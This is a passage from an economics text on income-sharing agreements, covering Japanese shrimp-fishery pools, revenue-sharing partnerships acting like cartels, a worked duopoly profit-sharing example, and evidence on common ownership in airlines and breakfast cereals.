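When the economists Jean-Philippe Platteau and Erika Seki asked shiroebi skippers why they pooled, none mentioned steadier income. According to Heintzelman and colleagues, the main reason they gave was to avoid crowding at the best fishing spots, and a secondary aim was to raise prices. Their reasons matter because a pool that steadies income could be a form of insurance, from which we would learn little about social dilemmas.

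Most groups don't pool, as Seki and Platteau note in *Coordination and Pooling Arrangements in Japanese Coastal Fisheries*. An obvious obstacle is that the best crews subsidize the others. In *Cooperation, status seeking and competitive behaviour*, Gaspart and Seki show that a pool of selfish crews can be fully efficient only if they all produce the same amount. Platteau and Seki (2007) add in *Heterogeneity, social esteem and feasibility of collective action* that more able members have a reason to leave.

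Suppose that without the race, ten crews would earn 100 each and an eleventh would earn 200. In an equal pool, the eleventh receives about 109. It gains from joining only if it would earn less than that without the pool, so the race must be costing it nearly half of its possible income. The other crews could let it keep a larger share, but they would first have to agree on the size, as with any unequal division.

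Both papers suggest that status can help a pool last. A skipper who enjoys being known as one of the best still has a reason to catch more than the others, even if everyone shares the money. In Suruga Bay, the most successful crews were the ones who proposed pooling. Uchida and Baba explain that these crews had the most experience and were the most worried that the fishery would collapse.

### What the fisheries cannot separate

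The Suruga Bay fishery combines income pooling with a committee that controls almost every decision at sea. It also has a fixed number of licences, a stock that stays inside the bay and almost no competing suppliers. Any of these could account for part of its success. A fishery with a strong enough committee might do as well without sharing any income.

The committee already existed when each district had its own pool, but crews often ignored its agreements. The system became stable after the districts merged their pools in 1977, which suggests that shared income gave crews a reason to obey. Uchida and Baba argue that allocating fishing spots wouldn't be stable without pooling, since somebody would have to accept the worse spots. But this is only one fishery, and crews had also had nine more years to learn from their mistakes.

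None of these fisheries provides an estimate of s*. Crews usually split their income equally, so there are no observations of what happens when they keep a half or a quarter of it. In Suruga Bay, crews also don't choose freely how much to fish. Sharing there supports rules about actions, whereas reward exchange is supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

### The same agreement with buyers outside it

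A higher shrimp price benefits the crews at the expense of the people who eat shrimp. In the theory of reward exchange, social welfare includes only the agents who share rewards. If their actions affect anyone else, an agreement can raise the members' total while lowering the combined total for members and outsiders.

Heintzelman and colleagues' 12 producers illustrate this. In their original example, the industry produces X and buyers pay a price of 19 − X. Separate producers charge about 4.2 and earn 18.2 in total. In four revenue-sharing groups, they charge 11 and earn 64, as much as a monopoly would. The producers gain 46, but buyers lose 77 in surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. The same contract, with the same numbers, prevented overfishing in the fishery.

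Cartels normally have to threaten future price wars to stop their members from selling more. These profit-sharing partnerships don't need such threats, because their members don't want to sell more, even in a market that operates only once. To an outsider, the industry would look like several firms competing vigorously. Heintzelman and colleagues warn antitrust authorities to watch for this arrangement in professions where partnerships are common, such as law, medicine and consulting.

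### A duopoly that shares profits

Firms can also acquire a stake in their rivals' profits directly. Suppose each of n firms maximises its own profit plus k times the profit of every other firm. Under reward exchange, only the ratio of an agent's stake in each other agent's reward to its stake in its own affects its choices, so it behaves like a firm with

k = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)).

For two firms, s = 3/4 corresponds to k = 1/3, and an equal split corresponds to k = 1.

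Now let two firms without costs sell the same product at a price of a minus their total output. If one firm produces x and the other y, the first firm maximises

x(a − x − y) + k × y(a − x − y).

Producing slightly more changes this by a − 2x − y − ky per extra unit. This change is zero at the firm's best output, so when both firms produce the same amount, each produces a/(3 + k). The price is then a(1 + k)/(3 + k), which rises from a/3 without sharing to 0.4a at s = 3/4 and a/2 at s = 1/2. The table shows the results for a = 60.

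| | No sharing | s = 3/4 | s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the rival's profit (k) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Output of each firm | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Price | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Profit of both firms | 800 | 864 | 900 |
| Buyers' surplus | 800 | 648 | 450 |
| Total including buyers | 1,600 | 1,512 | 1,350 |

An equal split solves the dilemma for the firms, which gain 100, but buyers lose 350. The firms reach their joint optimum only at an exactly equal split, which is why this kind of competition has an infinite selfishness level. Nearly two thirds of their extra profit comes from the first quarter of sharing, so an authority that worried only about complete mergers would miss most of the effect.

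This can happen without a contract between the firms. If the same investors own both, they gain little when one firm takes customers from the other. Economists call this common ownership, and often model it by assuming that managers maximise the value of their shareholders' portfolios, giving each shareholder influence in proportion to its stake. The weight k is then the sum, over all shareholders, of each one's stake in the firm times its stake in the rival, divided by the sum of their squared stakes in the firm.

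For example, suppose a fund owns 20 percent of each of two firms. Each firm also has another shareholder with 20 percent, who owns nothing in the rival, and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest. Small stakes almost vanish when squared, so k is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04) = 1/2. The firms should then behave as if each kept two thirds of its own profit, although the fund owns only a fifth of each. This result depends heavily on whether small shareholders really have so little influence.

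### Common ownership and air fares

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated such weights for the large American companies in the S&P 500. The average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. They attribute the rise mainly to a shift towards diversified investment, and less to the growth of the fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard.

In the duopoly above, a rise in the weight from 0.2 to 0.7 would increase the price from 22.5 to 27.6. But many companies in the index don't compete with each other, and the calculation assumes that managers follow these weights, as they would if they served their shareholders' combined interests.

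Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used data from 2001 to 2014 to test whether fares on an American airline route rose when the airlines serving it came to have more owners in common. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. The relationship still appeared when they looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

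The dispute is about how they measured common ownership. The measure takes each pair of airlines on a route, multiplies their market shares by the weight that one places on the other's profit, and adds up the results. It can therefore change even if nobody buys or sells airline stock. If two airlines go from carrying half of the passengers each to a split of 90 to 10, the product of their market shares falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Fares and market shares influence each other and both respond to demand, so the measure could be correlated with fares even if owners have no influence on them.

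Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) argue that this is what happened, in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They separated the parts of the measure and found that the relationship with fares came from market shares, not ownership or control. The results also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines during bankruptcy, when shareholders have little say. This is a strong objection to the best-known evidence that owners influence prices, but it doesn't rule out such influence in every industry.

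### Whether managers act on their owners' interests

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) tests which of two models of managers' behaviour better fits the prices of breakfast cereals. In the first, each company maximises its own profit, while in the second it also gives weight to its rivals' profits to the extent that they share owners. The second model implies considerably higher prices, but the first fitted the data better.

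A reward exchange contract changes the income of the agent that makes the decisions, whereas common ownership changes the interests of shareholders, who leave pricing to managers. A manager whose bonus depends only on the company's own profit is like an agent with s = 1, however many shares the owners hold in rivals. Owners who wanted softer competition would have to change the basis of managers' pay or persuade them in some other way.

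In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found some evidence that top managers' wealth depended less on their own company's performance when the company shared more of its owners with competitors. In their model, such managers put less effort into cutting costs, and the higher costs lead to higher prices even if the managers never think about their rivals. Weaker incentives could have other causes, though, and paying managers less for their own company's success is different from paying them when a rival succeeds.
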